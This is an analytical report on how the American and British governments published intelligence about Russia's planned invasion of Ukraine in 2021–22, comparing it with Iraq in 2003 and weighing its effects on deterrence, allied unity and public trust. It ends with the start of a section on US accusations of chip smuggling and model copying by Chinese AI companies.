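Less has come out about how ministers in London chose what to publish, but the British government was used to making such decisions. In 2016 it set up the National Cyber Security Centre, which publicly blames foreign states for cyberattacks, and in 2017 it set up a team to assess threats from hostile states. After Russian agents tried to kill the defector Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain used public statements and private briefings to persuade its partners to expel Russian intelligence officers. Dylan and Maguire argue that both countries therefore already had staff and procedures for vetting intelligence on Ukraine, and they see the Ukraine releases as the next step in an existing practice.

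The Ministry of Defence also began posting short intelligence updates online in February. It issued them daily once the war started, mostly on the progress of Russian forces. Many used the official British terms for probability, such as "we judge it to be highly likely", a caveat that the 2002 dossier might have left out. But most updates were too short to explain the reasoning behind these judgements.

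### The fake video

On 3 February, Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, told reporters that Russia was planning to film a fake massacre of Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine. He said the film would show corpses, actors playing mourners, and Ukrainian military equipment, including Turkish-made drones. This met more open disbelief than any other claim the two governments made public, though Britain said its own analysis supported it. The timing mattered because the lower house of Russia's parliament was about to consider a bill to treat the separatist areas of eastern Ukraine as independent.

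Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked Price for his evidence. Price replied that his statement was the evidence, because it came from declassified intelligence. "That's not evidence, Ned. That's you saying it," Lee answered. He mentioned the weapons Iraq had turned out not to have and the assurances before Kabul fell to the Taliban in August 2021. Price eventually said that people who doubted the American and British governments could "find solace" in what the Russians were putting out.

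Lee was right that Price had given reporters only a conclusion, and that declassifying it did not supply the evidence behind it. Price may have needed to protect a source, but he could have said so without suggesting that a reporter who asked for proof preferred Russian propaganda.

Harrington used the episode to ask who should bear the burden of proof if the video never appeared. A government making such a claim knows it may never be able to show whether the warning worked or was wrong, so it should at least say how confident its analysts are and whether the plan is final or only an option.

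### From "imminent" to "convinced"

Officials were more certain about Russia's preparations than about whether Putin had decided to invade. In late January they called an invasion "imminent", and Zelensky complained to Biden that this language was a mistake because he feared investors would flee and the stock market would fall. The White House dropped the word, and Jen Psaki, its press secretary, explained that "imminent" had wrongly implied the Americans knew Putin had decided.

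Officials were also unsure about the timing. Some thought Putin would wait until the Beijing Winter Olympics ended on 20 February to avoid annoying the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. But on 10 February the agencies told the White House that the attack might come around the 16th or 17th. The next day Sullivan told Americans to leave Ukraine immediately. The intelligence confused even the people collecting it, because Russian field commanders had not received the war plans and many soldiers did not know they were about to fight.

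When 16 February passed without an invasion, critics accused the Americans of crying wolf. According to Jones, the administration moved from a specific date to a range of dates, then stopped giving any. The specific date had made the warning more urgent and easier to test, but it gave Moscow something to mock. Russia was claiming to withdraw some units, and American officials replied that it had added about 7,000 troops.

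Blinken spoke to the UN Security Council on 17 February, 19 years after Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq there. Blinken acknowledged that some people doubted the American information because earlier intelligence "ultimately did not bear out", and said he was there "not to start a war, but to prevent one". He said he expected Russia to manufacture a pretext, hold theatrical emergency meetings of its leaders, and then attack with missiles and tanks.

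Blinken played no recordings and showed no photographs, so he gave his audience less evidence to examine than Powell had. Powell had used intelligence to argue that the United States might need to attack Iraq, whereas Blinken was trying to dissuade Russia from attacking Ukraine. Governments that doubted Blinken could therefore prepare for an invasion, which was a much smaller commitment than joining a war, and they could soon see whether his prediction came true.

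The next day Biden told reporters he was "convinced" that Putin had decided to go to war. According to *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, the US agencies said they had intelligence that Russian commanders had received orders to proceed. On 21 February Putin recognised the two separatist regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states, and on 24 February Russia invaded.

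## What did the 2022 disclosures achieve?

American and British officials hoped that exposing Russia's plans would discourage an invasion, unite their allies and discredit Moscow's excuses for war. Russia invaded anyway, less than twelve weeks after the first major release. The allies did unite, and Western governments dismissed the excuses, but it is hard to say how much of this the releases caused, because the invasion itself gave governments a strong reason to do both.

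### Deterrence

Analysts disagree about whether officials expected the releases to deter Russia. C. Anthony Pfaff, introducing Jones's study, writes that the disclosure "aimed to deter, or at least disrupt" the campaign. The historian Hew Strachan, in a foreword reproduced in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation 4.4* (2024), also says that Western agencies published their conclusions partly to deter. Riemer, in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022), thinks deterrence was probably not the aim. He argues that a government that meant to fight for Ukraine would have guarded its best sources for use during the war, so by publishing, Western governments showed that they did not intend to fight.

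Riemer's argument explains why Putin may have found the releases unthreatening. It is less useful for understanding what officials hoped for, since a government can rule out fighting and still think a warning is worth trying.

Some critics claimed that the publicity had left Putin no way to back down, but Riemer doubts it. If Putin was bluffing to win concessions, the releases made his threat more believable and gave him more to bargain with. If he was set on war, exposure could not have stopped him, though it may have made him attack sooner.

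Bettina Renz, a professor of international security at Nottingham, argues that the West never had a clear strategy to deter this invasion, so deterrence did not really fail. On the US Army War College's podcast Decisive Point, she said that after 2014 NATO had concentrated on protecting its own members. It repeatedly ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine, and much of its aid to Kyiv went to long-term reforms such as fighting corruption. Western governments talked about sanctions, and threatened to arm Ukraine only when an invasion was almost inevitable, which she called "too little and too late".

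Echevarria (2024), in *Deterring War without Threatening War*, replies that the West had both a policy and a strategy for deterring an attack on Ukraine. Meisel (2023) likewise cites clear American threats of a "swift, severe and united response" through sanctions, and the promise of more defensive equipment for Ukraine's army. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a strategy. The threats were real, but Renz is surely right that they did not convince Putin the consequences would be unacceptable. Publishing his plans could not make up for that failure, especially as Russia had massed its army in full view of commercial satellites.

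How much the failure reveals about disclosure depends on when Putin decided to invade. In March 2022 The Intercept, an American news site, reported that CIA assessments in December and January still said he had not committed himself. If that was right, the early releases came before he had committed himself and still failed to deter him. But the officials who described the assessments would not say what intelligence they were based on, and the site acknowledged that he might have decided earlier. According to *Zákulisie spravodajského triumfu, ktorý nik nechcel počuť*, a summary in the Slovak newspaper Pravda, the Guardian's 2026 reconstruction found that the CIA never established the date for certain. Some analysts later traced the decision to the first half of 2020, in which case the releases probably never had a chance of preventing the invasion.

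### Delay and disruption

A more modest claim is that exposure slowed the Russians down. Riemer infers that the releases unsettled Russian leaders just before a major operation, led them to hunt for leaks and made it harder to convince the Ukrainians that they were safe. He also thinks Moscow cancelled or changed its plans for creating a pretext and replacing the government in Kyiv.

He is careful to say "apparently" and "presumably", and the evidence is thin. He cites reports that Russia had arrested senior intelligence officers, but the Kremlin also had reason to punish officers who had told it Ukraine would collapse. The plan to replace the government is even weaker evidence. Russia never captured Kyiv, so it could not have installed Yevhen Murayev or anyone else there, whether or not Britain had named him.

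Russia did not attack on 16 February, the date American officials had given. Perhaps publication persuaded Putin to wait. He may equally have been waiting for the Beijing Olympics to end, or the date may have been wrong.

Ukraine did gain time to prepare. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) credits the warnings with giving Western governments time to equip and train Ukrainian forces. Britain began flying in anti-tank weapons in mid-January 2022. But ministers could have sent those weapons based on secret intelligence alone. Publication may have had the smaller benefit of making the shipments easier to defend at home.

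### Allied unity

Supporters of disclosure make their strongest claims about its effect on the alliance. *Open Secrets*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, calls the strategy "very effective" and says it let the United States rally its allies and respond quickly. Riemer counts the united front among the West's biggest achievements in the crisis.

The allies moved fast. Many doubted that Russia would attack, but their officials spent the winter drafting sanctions with the Americans in case it did. On 22 February Germany halted approval of Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia, and the European Union adopted its first sanctions a day later. By 26 February the main Western powers had agreed to cut some Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, and to stop Russia's central bank from using much of its foreign reserves.

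In 2014, by contrast, the European Union did not restrict whole sectors of the Russian economy until the end of July, four months after Russia annexed Crimea and two weeks after a missile shot down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine. At the UN General Assembly, 100 countries supported Ukraine's territorial integrity in March 2014, and 141 condemned the invasion in March 2022. The comparison seems to favour disclosure, because Western governments had published far less intelligence in 2014, but Russia had also used much less force then and had denied using any.

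Gustafson and his co-authors conclude that the American assessments had no immediate effect on doubtful allies. French military intelligence was convinced only on the evening before the attack, after receiving intelligence from other NATO members. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began, and Der Spiegel reported that special forces had to get him out in a hastily arranged mission. In 2023 he conceded that the British and Americans had been "a little more courageous" in their judgements.

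Sullivan did not think more evidence would have helped. Dagens' *How the CIA and MI6 predicted Russia's invasion*, which summarises the Guardian's investigation, quotes him recalling that the doubters "were simply convinced that such a scenario didn't make sense". Others were thinking of Iraq. Pravda reports that one European foreign minister told Blinken he was old enough to remember 2003 and had believed the Americans then.

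At least one release seems to have made matters worse. According to the headline of Інше ТВ's *Війна, про яку знали, та не могли повірити* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of the Guardian's account, the claim about Murayev made European politicians even more sceptical. People who already thought an invasion was absurd probably found the claim even more absurd because it named a puppet leader.

The invasion itself is therefore the main alternative explanation for allied unity. *Did Germany Contribute to Deterrence Failure against Russia in Early 2022* notes that Germany changed course drastically once the attack began. Ukraine's unexpected resistance also gave other governments a reason to help. And the United States had reassured its allies in other ways, such as sending surveillance aircraft and cyber-defence teams to NATO countries, which Jones counts among the successes of American intelligence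 sharing.

A more sceptical analysis in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, argues that Biden already distrusted Putin and that public intelligence at best reinforced what policymakers believed. A better test will come when public intelligence contradicts their beliefs. European governments that doubted Russia would invade had faced something like that test before the invasion, and most of them did not change their view. The private warnings did get them to prepare for a war they did not expect, and this preparation probably explains the speed of the sanctions better than the public releases do.

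### What became of the predicted pretexts?

In a statement Harrington quotes, Biden said the United States had shared evidence about Russia's false pretexts "so that there can be no confusion or cover-up". Officials had described several pretexts in advance, and some later appeared in a cruder form.

| What officials predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A staged attack on Russians or Russian speakers | Separatists published several doubtful or faked attacks, but Putin did not rest his case for war on any one of them |
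| A video of a massacre, with corpses, mourners and Turkish-made drones | No such video appeared, though one staged bombing apparently used corpses |
| False accusations about chemical weapons | Separatists claimed that saboteurs had attacked chlorine tanks |
| Theatrical emergency meetings | Putin held a televised meeting of his security council on 21 February |

Much of the evidence of fakery came from people with no access to secret intelligence. Bellingcat, which investigates using public material, examined several of the videos with other researchers. On 18 February the separatist leaders in Donetsk and Luhansk announced an urgent evacuation, supposedly because Ukraine was about to attack. Data in the video files showed that they had recorded the announcements two days earlier. The video of the attack on the chlorine tanks had a creation date ten days before the separatists published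 it, and its makers had apparently taken the explosion sounds from an old recording of a Finnish military exercise.

On 22 February separatists showed journalists burnt-out vehicles and bodies, and blamed a Ukrainian roadside bomb. A forensic specialist told Bellingcat that one skull had cuts like those made in an autopsy. Somebody had probably put a corpse from a morgue in one of the vehicles. The scene was close to what Price, the State Department's spokesman, had described on 3 February. It made his claim much easier to believe, though it did not show that the particular video he described had ever existed.

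The warnings did not reduce the flow of propaganda. *An Avalanche of Images on Telegram Preceded Russia's Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine* (Theisen, Yankoski and colleagues, 2024) examined posts from 989 Russian military bloggers on the messaging service Telegram. In the two weeks before the invasion, the number of posts rose by 8,925 per cent, or about ninetyfold, and the number of images by 5,352 per cent. The researchers also found more manipulated political images. The study did not test the effect of the American and British releases, and its figures do not measure whether readers believed the posts.

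Prebuttal could have helped in a different way, by making foreign journalists suspicious of the videos from the start. Dan Lomas wrote for RUSI on the day of the invasion that the approach had served to counter Russian disinformation, but that its effect on Russia might never be known. The poor quality of the fakes may have other explanations, such as that their makers were careless or cared only about viewers of Russian television. When Putin announced the war, he relied mainly on broad claims about NATO and a supposed genocide in eastern Ukraine, which did not depend on any single video.

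The best-supported conclusion is that the warnings prepared foreign audiences for fakes that did appear. The claim that they forced Moscow to abandon a more convincing operation is still a guess.

### Wrong dates and the fall of Kyiv

American officials gave several dates for the attack. Some thought 20 January likely, and Biden later told allies it might come on 16 February, according to Gustafson and colleagues. They think the errors were forgivable because the final forecast was off by only days, and an army already in position may be able to attack at a few hours' notice. That is a fair defence of the analysts, but also a good reason for officials not to announce a date.

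The forecast of what would happen next was much less accurate. In October The Intercept (2022) reported that American intelligence had expected Kyiv to fall in a week or two at most. The CIA was already planning to support an insurgency after a Russian victory, and the administration secretly withdrew some important intelligence personnel from Ukraine. One former senior official said the agency "got it completely wrong". The Guardian's account, reprinted in the Taipei Times as *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), concludes that MI6 made the same mistake.

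In October 2021 American officials assessed that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. This may well have been an accurate report of Russian thinking, but it was little evidence of whether the Russians were right. Western agencies knew a great deal about the plan but overestimated the Russian army's ability to carry it out.

The French had made nearly the opposite mistake. They judged the obstacles correctly but assumed they would deter Putin. Gustafson and his co-authors call this mirror-imaging, which means assuming an adversary weighs risks as you would. A government that combined the American view of Putin's intentions with the French view of his army would have had the best forecast.

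The mistaken forecast that Kyiv would fall within days gave governments less reason to send Ukraine heavy weapons, because Russia might capture them. The public warnings also gave Ukrainians reason to think resistance was hopeless, although many fought anyway.

### Public warnings and the CIA's private view

Officials' public statements were partly consistent with the CIA's reported view in January that Putin had not yet decided whether to invade. Sullivan had said in December that Putin had not made a decision. But on 19 January Biden told reporters, "my guess is he will move in", and later that month officials called an invasion "imminent" before they stopped using the word.

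An analyst can think an attack is likely and still believe the leader has not ordered it. Dagens reports that when Biden asked Burns in November whether Putin would invade, Burns said yes. That was a prediction, while the agency's written reports addressed whether Putin had decided. Members of the public who heard that Russia was "planning" an invasion could easily have missed this distinction.

Officials' public claims in 2022 were closer to the intelligence than in the Iraq case, where officials said intelligence had established things it had not. In 2022 they usually said that Putin had not decided to invade, and Biden said he was "convinced" of a decision only in February, when the agencies had also become convinced. The clearest lapse was describing an invasion as "imminent".

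The Intercept also says that Biden turned to publishing intelligence in February, when he had few other options left, but the releases had already begun in early December.

### The cost to Ukraine

In January, Zelensky complained that the warnings would hurt Ukraine's economy. His complaint gained some support on 12 February, when the Dutch airline KLM stopped flying to Ukraine, a day after Sullivan told Americans to leave the country.

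In August 2022 Zelensky told the Washington Post that if he had repeated the American warnings to Ukrainians, the country would have lost $7 billion a month from the previous October. He was estimating what might have happened, so the figure does not measure the damage the disclosures did. That damage would be hard to calculate, because investors could also see some 150,000 Russian troops on the border and had reason to leave whatever Washington said.

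Keeping calm had drawbacks too. Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in Donbas, in the east, and treated the Russian forces north of Kyiv as a diversion. At the start of the invasion, Russia outnumbered the defenders in the north by about twelve to one. Zelensky had more to fear from an economic panic than Biden did, so his complaint was reasonable, but some of the preparations he put off would have been useful.

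### The risk to sources

The releases carried the usual risk of exposing sources, which Jones thinks even careful vetting cannot eliminate. Riemer adds that a government with a reputation for publishing intelligence may find it harder to recruit informants.

Firstpost's *The risks countries are facing for sharing intelligence inputs* points out that senior British officials, including the head of GCHQ, publicly praised this use of intelligence without addressing the risks. Neither government would be likely to announce that it had lost a source, so the lack of any known loss is weak evidence that the releases were safe.

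The Americans still had some access to Russian plans by the time of the invasion. On 23 February, after weeks of publishing intelligence, they warned Zelensky that Russia would attack within 48 hours. The size of the operation may have helped protect their sources. As Putin's orders passed through the army and government, more people learned of the plan, which would have made it harder for Russian investigators to trace any one leak.

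### What researchers have found

A 2025 journal article compares the releases on Ukraine with the case for war in Iraq and with Israel's war against Hamas, in which Israel published far less intelligence. The study is qualitative and draws on declassified reports, official statements, news coverage and earlier scholarship. It concludes that disclosure was "highly effective" in countering Russian disinformation and strengthening Western unity, but that its value as a deterrent is uncertain.

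The first of these findings is stronger than the method can support. The comparison shows how differently governments use intelligence in public, but it does not measure what allies or citizens believed before and after each release, or separate the effect of the releases from that of the invasion. It also mistakes the forecast of 175,000 troops for a count of troops already on the border.

The daily British updates are harder still to judge because they had several purposes. Riemer credits American and British reporting with giving a balanced picture of the fighting. When Ukrainian sources raised alarms about the nuclear sites at Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia, Western and international bodies quickly corrected them. But he thinks the two governments also wanted to damage the Russian army's image and morale. He feared this could prolong the war, since Putin might want to restore his army's reputation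 with a clear victory before stopping.

### The warning to China

A year after the invasion, the Biden administration tried the same method with China. On 18 February 2023 Blinken met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Munich and warned him against arming Russia. He then told CBS News that the US had information that China was considering "lethal support". Beijing denied it. Burns told the same network that the CIA was confident Chinese leaders were considering such support, but had seen no final decision and no shipments. He was more careful than officials had been in much of what they said about Russia, because he explained what the CIA had not seen as well as what it believed.

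Washington did not detect any large deliveries of Chinese weapons in the following months. The warning may have worked, or Chinese leaders may have considered sending weapons and decided against it for their own reasons, such as their trade with Europe. If the warning did work, Blinken's private message to Wang may have been enough without the television interview.

According to the Washington Post, one of the documents Jack Teixeira leaked that spring summarised an intercepted Russian report that China had approved deliveries of weapons and wanted to disguise them as civilian goods. American officials said they had still seen no such deliveries. The report may have been wrong, or China may have changed its mind after the warning.

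Chinese companies meanwhile sold Russia large quantities of machine tools and electronics that its arms factories could use. In October 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned two Chinese companies over the production of long-range attack drones for Russia. It said this was the first time it had penalised Chinese firms for making complete weapons systems with Russian partners.

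## How can the public judge an intelligence claim when the evidence is secret?

People outside government usually have to decide whether to believe an intelligence claim long before anyone can prove it right or wrong. Although they can't inspect the intercepts or question the informants, they can consider what kind of claim it is, who is making it, and what else they would expect to see if it were true. By these tests, the warnings about Ukraine deserved more belief than the claims about Iraq, and people could see much of the difference at the time.

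### Iraq and Ukraine on six points

| Point | Iraq, 2002–03 | Ukraine, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stocks or visible troops | Hidden stocks and secret production | Troops in the open, but secret plans for them |
| Independent checks | UN inspectors, but only from November 2002 | Commercial satellites and local videos throughout |
| Date by which the claim could fail | None | Early 2022, later mid-February |
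| What the publishers wanted to do | Disarm Iraq, by invasion if necessary | Prevent an invasion and prepare allies for one |
| Caveats and dissents | Officials cut many of them | Officials usually admitted doubt about Putin's decision, but seldom mentioned confidence levels or dissents |
| Cost to the publishers of a false claim | Heavy, but only after the invasion | Embarrassment within weeks |

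A few hundred tons of chemical agent could be stored in warehouses, so outsiders could not tell from a distance whether Iraq had it. Russia had well over 100,000 troops in position, too many to hide, but photographs of them did not settle whether Putin meant to use them. Dylan and Maguire write that London and Washington at first relied mainly on open sources and less sensitive images of Russian forces. They write that in January and February the two governments said more about covert plots, probably drawing on more sensitive intelligence. A reader could reasonably have accepted the claims about troops and kept an open mind about the plots.

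Harrington writes that before the invasion of Ukraine, the public had an "exceptionally coherent" picture that combined open reporting with formerly secret intelligence. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) argue in *Private Eyes in the Sky* that private groups with access to satellites now provide alternative information that can verify government claims. Inspectors provided a check in Iraq too, and in one way a better one, because they could enter a suspect building, while a satellite company could only photograph it from above. But an independent check is of little use if governments won't wait for the result, and the inspectors returned to Iraq after Congress had voted, and American officials discounted what they reported.

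Governments can also release the raw material. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Moscow denied involvement, and the American ambassador to the UN released recordings of the Soviet pilots' conversations. Other countries could listen and decide for themselves, which nobody could do with the fake video that American officials described in 2022. Officials can still misrepresent what they release, as Powell did when he misquoted one of the recordings he played.

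If Russia had not attacked Ukraine in early 2022, the forecast that it would do so would have looked wrong by the summer. The claim that Iraq had hidden weapons came with no date, and officials could explain any failed search by saying that the weapons were well hidden. A date helps the public judge a claim only if nobody intervenes before it passes. In March 2026 Trump claimed that Iran would have had a bomb within two weeks, but American forces were already bombing Iran. A warning can also prevent the event it predicts, which Dylan and Maguire call a "self-negating prophecy". In 1961 British intelligence believed that Iraq was about to attack newly independent Kuwait. Britain sent forces and no attack came, so the public could not tell whether the forces had deterred an invasion or Iraq had never planned one.

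A government that wants a war has a reason to publish weak reports that support going to war. In 2022 NATO had ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine, so the Americans and British had less reason to exaggerate, but they did want France and Germany to take a harder line with Moscow. According to Dylan and Maguire, French intelligence was suspicious of American and British motives, and the campaign was partly meant to influence France. But the French were wrong about the invasion, and their head of military intelligence, General Eric Vidaud, lost his job. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it does not make a claim false.

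Governments handled caveats better in 2022 than in 2002, but still not well. The JIC had judged by late 2021 that an invasion was "highly likely", but few of the main releases gave readers such an estimate. Commentators dropped caveats too. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* criticised the releases, yet wrote that officials had revealed that Russia "had produced" the fake video, when the State Department had said only that Russia was planning one.

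The risk of being proved wrong was a weaker safeguard against false claims than it may seem. By the time searchers established that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, the war had already happened, and Bush and Blair both won re-election. In 2022, a false alarm about a Russian invasion of Ukraine would have embarrassed officials almost at once, a few months after the fall of Kabul. But they could have said that their warning had made Putin change his mind, and Ukraine would have suffered most of the economic damage.

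### How much should publication change a reader's mind?

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief given new evidence, is a way to work out how much these differences matter. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of one, so it should not change anyone's belief in the claim.

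The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival country has a secret weapon. A neighbouring government would have an 80 per cent chance of publishing the claim if it were true and a 40 per cent chance if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true and 700 false, and the government would publish 240 of the true ones and 280 of the false ones. A reader who sees one published should therefore put the chance that it is true at 240 in 520, or about 46 per cent.

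If the government wants a war and would publish a false claim with probability 0.7, the ratio falls to 1.14, and the reader learns very little from publication. The table also includes two kinds of independent evidence. Satellite images that appear to show the weapon exist for half of the true claims and one in 20 of the false ones, so they are ten times more likely if the claim is true. A search by inspectors has a 50% chance of finding a weapon that exists.

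| What the reader knows | True claims | False claims | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| A government has published the claim | 240 | 280 | 46% |
| A government that wants war has published it | 240 | 490 | 33% |
| A government has published it, and independent images support it | 120 | 14 | 90% |
| A government that wants war has published it, and independent images support it | 120 | about 25 | 83% |
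| A government has published it, and a search has found nothing | 120 | 280 | 30% |

The government's motive greatly affects how much the public should believe its claim when its word is the only evidence, but matters little once it publishes the images. In this example, the fruitless search exactly cancels the effect of publishing them. American officials in early 2003 should have lowered their estimate of the chance that Iraq had banned weapons as inspectors kept finding nothing, but they did not.

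The 0.7 does not depend on anyone lying, because officials who want a war and sincerely believe in the weapon will also publish weak reports, as happened in 2002. A suspicious motive does not make the claim less likely than it was before publication, and readers should go on believing roughly what they believed before. A reader who already put the chance at 80 per cent, as many people might have done with a dictator who had used chemical weapons, would move only to 82 per cent after hearing the claim from a government that wanted war.

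The ratio of ten for the images is generous. The ratio depends on how well the images rule out other explanations. Powell's photograph of a truck beside a bunker would have looked much the same if the truck carried water, so its ratio was close to one. Photographs of Russian tanks showed clearly that Russia had massed them, but Russia would have needed tanks for a bluff too. If the photographs were only one and a half times as likely with an invasion planned as with a bluff, they would raise the probability of an invasion from 46 per cent to just 56. Evidence of field hospitals and blood supplies would have a higher ratio, because a bluff needs them less.

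By the same arithmetic, a second government's agreement would raise the 46 per cent to 63 if it reached the same conclusion from its own sources, with the same ratio of two, but should not change it if that government was repeating its ally's report. Britain and the United States had worked together on Russia, so Britain's agreement over Ukraine fell somewhere between these two cases.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real government, but the method is still useful because it makes the reader ask how likely the announcement would have been if the claim were false.

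### Is the comparison only hindsight?

A sceptic could reply that the officials who warned of an invasion in 2022 look honest because Russia invaded. They withheld most of their evidence, and Blinken showed the Security Council less than Powell had. If Putin had withdrawn his troops, critics might now cite the same press briefings as another example of officials exaggerating a threat.

A difference between the two cases is useful to the public only if a newspaper reader could have seen it before knowing how either case ended. Four of the six points meet that test, and all four favoured the warnings about Ukraine. On 17 February 2022 a reader knew that Russia's troops were in plain view, that private companies were photographing them, that the forecast would soon prove right or wrong, and that Washington was threatening sanctions and had no plan to fight. In October 2002 a reader knew that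 the alleged weapons were hidden, that inspectors had not worked in Iraq since 1998, that there was no date by which the claim would prove right or wrong, and that Bush was asking Congress for authority to go to war.

Readers could work out that a false alarm over Ukraine would soon become obvious, but they couldn't tell how much it would harm the people who raised it.

The public could not judge whether the published claims had kept the caveats in the classified assessments. Readers could look for words like "probably", but they needed the classified text to see which ones officials had removed. Inquiries later compared the published and classified texts for Iraq. Most of what the public knows about the classified assessments on Ukraine comes from officials' recollections and press reports. The more favourable verdict on the 2022 disclosures is therefore based on weaker evidence, and could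 change if the papers are released.

The objection holds for that point but not for the other four. Those four justified taking the threat of invasion seriously and preparing for it, but they did not justify certainty. They also gave little support to the claims about a puppet government or a fake massacre, which outsiders could not check. A reader who put the chance of invasion at 70 per cent would not have been foolish even if Putin had withdrawn. Likewise, the British dossier would still have overstated its evidence even if troops had found the weapons.

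The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, so Syria in 2013 is a useful third case. The British government wanted to take part in strikes, the public could not see who had fired the rockets, and there was no date by which the claim could be proved wrong. A reader applying these tests would have been wary, yet the main claim was well supported. The tests help readers decide how much to believe on a government's word alone, but a claim that does badly on them may still be true.

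### How people respond in experiments

People take cues from how a claim reaches them. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examined quasi-secrecy, the selective revelation of foreign policy secrets, in two survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Messages from anonymous officials increased support for a government's covert action compared with messages that people could attribute to a source. The effect came from what people inferred about the action's success, and did not depend on the politics of the source or the audience. Because the experiments measured support for covert action, they are only indirect evidence of how people would receive a warning about a foreign threat.

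News reports about secret intelligence often quote anonymous officials. *In the Name of National Interest*, a University of California, San Diego dissertation, found that 43.8 per cent of all quotations in a collection of news articles about drone strikes came from unnamed people. Most of what they said was neutral or supported government policy. The dissertation argues that readers find such sources credible partly because a government has more reason to punish someone who leaks a true secret than someone who makes one up. An anonymous source therefore seems to be risking punishment to tell the truth, although an official giving an approved briefing takes no such risk.

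People also rate information more highly when they think it is secret. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) describes three experiments by the psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd. On a scale from 1 to 11, people rated the quality of information at an average of 7.46 when they thought it was secret and 6.93 when they thought it was public. The difference is about 5 per cent of the scale, too small to explain support for a war by itself. Readers are still wrong to give secret information extra credit, because secrecy does not make a report more accurate.

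Leaks may both convince the public and harm the government. An online experiment in *Hacking the discourse* found that people considered leaked emails more credible than other anonymously sourced political information. In Switzerland, *The Damaging Effect of Leaks* tested 2,208 people's reactions to news that outside groups had helped to write a bill. Trust fell significantly more when the news came from a leak than when it came from a minister's press conference or a freedom of information request. Neither experiment was about intelligence, but the Swiss result suggests that a government has a reason to announce a secret itself if it expects the secret to get out.

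The accuser's reputation may matter more than the route. In large survey experiments in India, South Africa, Turkey and Indonesia, an accusation that Russia had violated international law persuaded some groups when it came from the International Criminal Court. The same accusation from the United States failed to persuade, and often backfired, because people did not find the United States credible. In terms of the Bayesian example, they thought Washington would probably have made the accusation whether or not it was true.

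People also seem to care a good deal about results. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* reports three experiments on American attitudes to covert action, which found that the public cared more about the outcome than about whether the government had kept the operation secret. If people judge disclosures in the same way, a government that turns out to be right will face few questions about the evidence it withheld. That would make the hindsight problem worse, because officials would learn from their success that they can do without evidence next time.

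### Party and trust in American intelligence

Most Americans trust their intelligence agencies to do their main job. *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* (Busby, Nguyen and Slick, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of respondents in 2024 considered the agencies necessary and vital to protecting the country, while 12 per cent saw them as a threat to civil liberties. Eighty per cent thought the agencies were effective at discovering the plans of hostile governments, the skill that mattered most over Ukraine.

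But this trust partly depends on who is president. Under Trump, the share of Republicans who credited the agencies with preventing terrorist attacks rose from 75 per cent in 2017 to 85 per cent in 2018, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (2020). Between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, as Biden replaced Trump, the share of Republicans who called the agencies vital fell significantly and the share of Democrats rose. From 2021 to 2024, between 69 and 73 per cent of Democrats and between 51 and 67 per cent of Republicans called them vital.

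Views of the agencies were similarly divided between people who approved of Biden and those who disapproved. In each year of his presidency, more than seven in ten of those who approved called the agencies vital, compared with about half of those who disapproved. In 2024, 15 per cent of those who disapproved called the agencies a threat to civil liberties, compared with 6 per cent of those who approved.

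Some of this may be reasonable. A voter who thinks a president is dishonest has good reason to give his announcements less weight, but not to discount a commercial satellite photograph, which is equally good evidence whoever is in office. The surveys asked about the agencies in general, so they can't show how many people disbelieved a particular warning because of the president who issued it.

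## What has the US government said publicly about chip smuggling and model copying by Chinese AI companies?

Since June 2025, American officials have made two main accusations against Chinese AI companies: that they obtain advanced chips in breach of US export controls, and that they train their models on answers taken from American models. Unnamed officials made the main claims about chips in interviews with Reuters. The claims about copying have become more formal, and in September 2026 three federal agencies published an advisory naming six companies. Prosecutors have also charged people with smuggling chips, and they have to prove those charges in court.

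The early claims mostly concerned DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. In January 2025 it released R1, which it said was as good as the leading American models. It had said that the computing used to train an earlier model, V3, cost about $5.6 million, a fraction of what its American rivals were spending. Using banned chips or training on answers copied from other models would each help explain how DeepSeek had done so well for so little money.

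### What the chip rules forbid

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send Nvidia's H100 chip to China, because the US government fears that China could use such chips to strengthen its armed forces or overtake American AI. Nvidia made a weaker version, the H800, which it could legally sell there for a time. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The newer, more powerful Blackwell chips remained off limits.

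Smugglers get round the rules by buying chips in a country where the sale is legal. A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, can order the chips and send them on to China. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises reporting that buyers installed chips in data centres abroad, waited for an inspection by the companies that develop the server equipment, then took the servers apart and shipped the chips to China.

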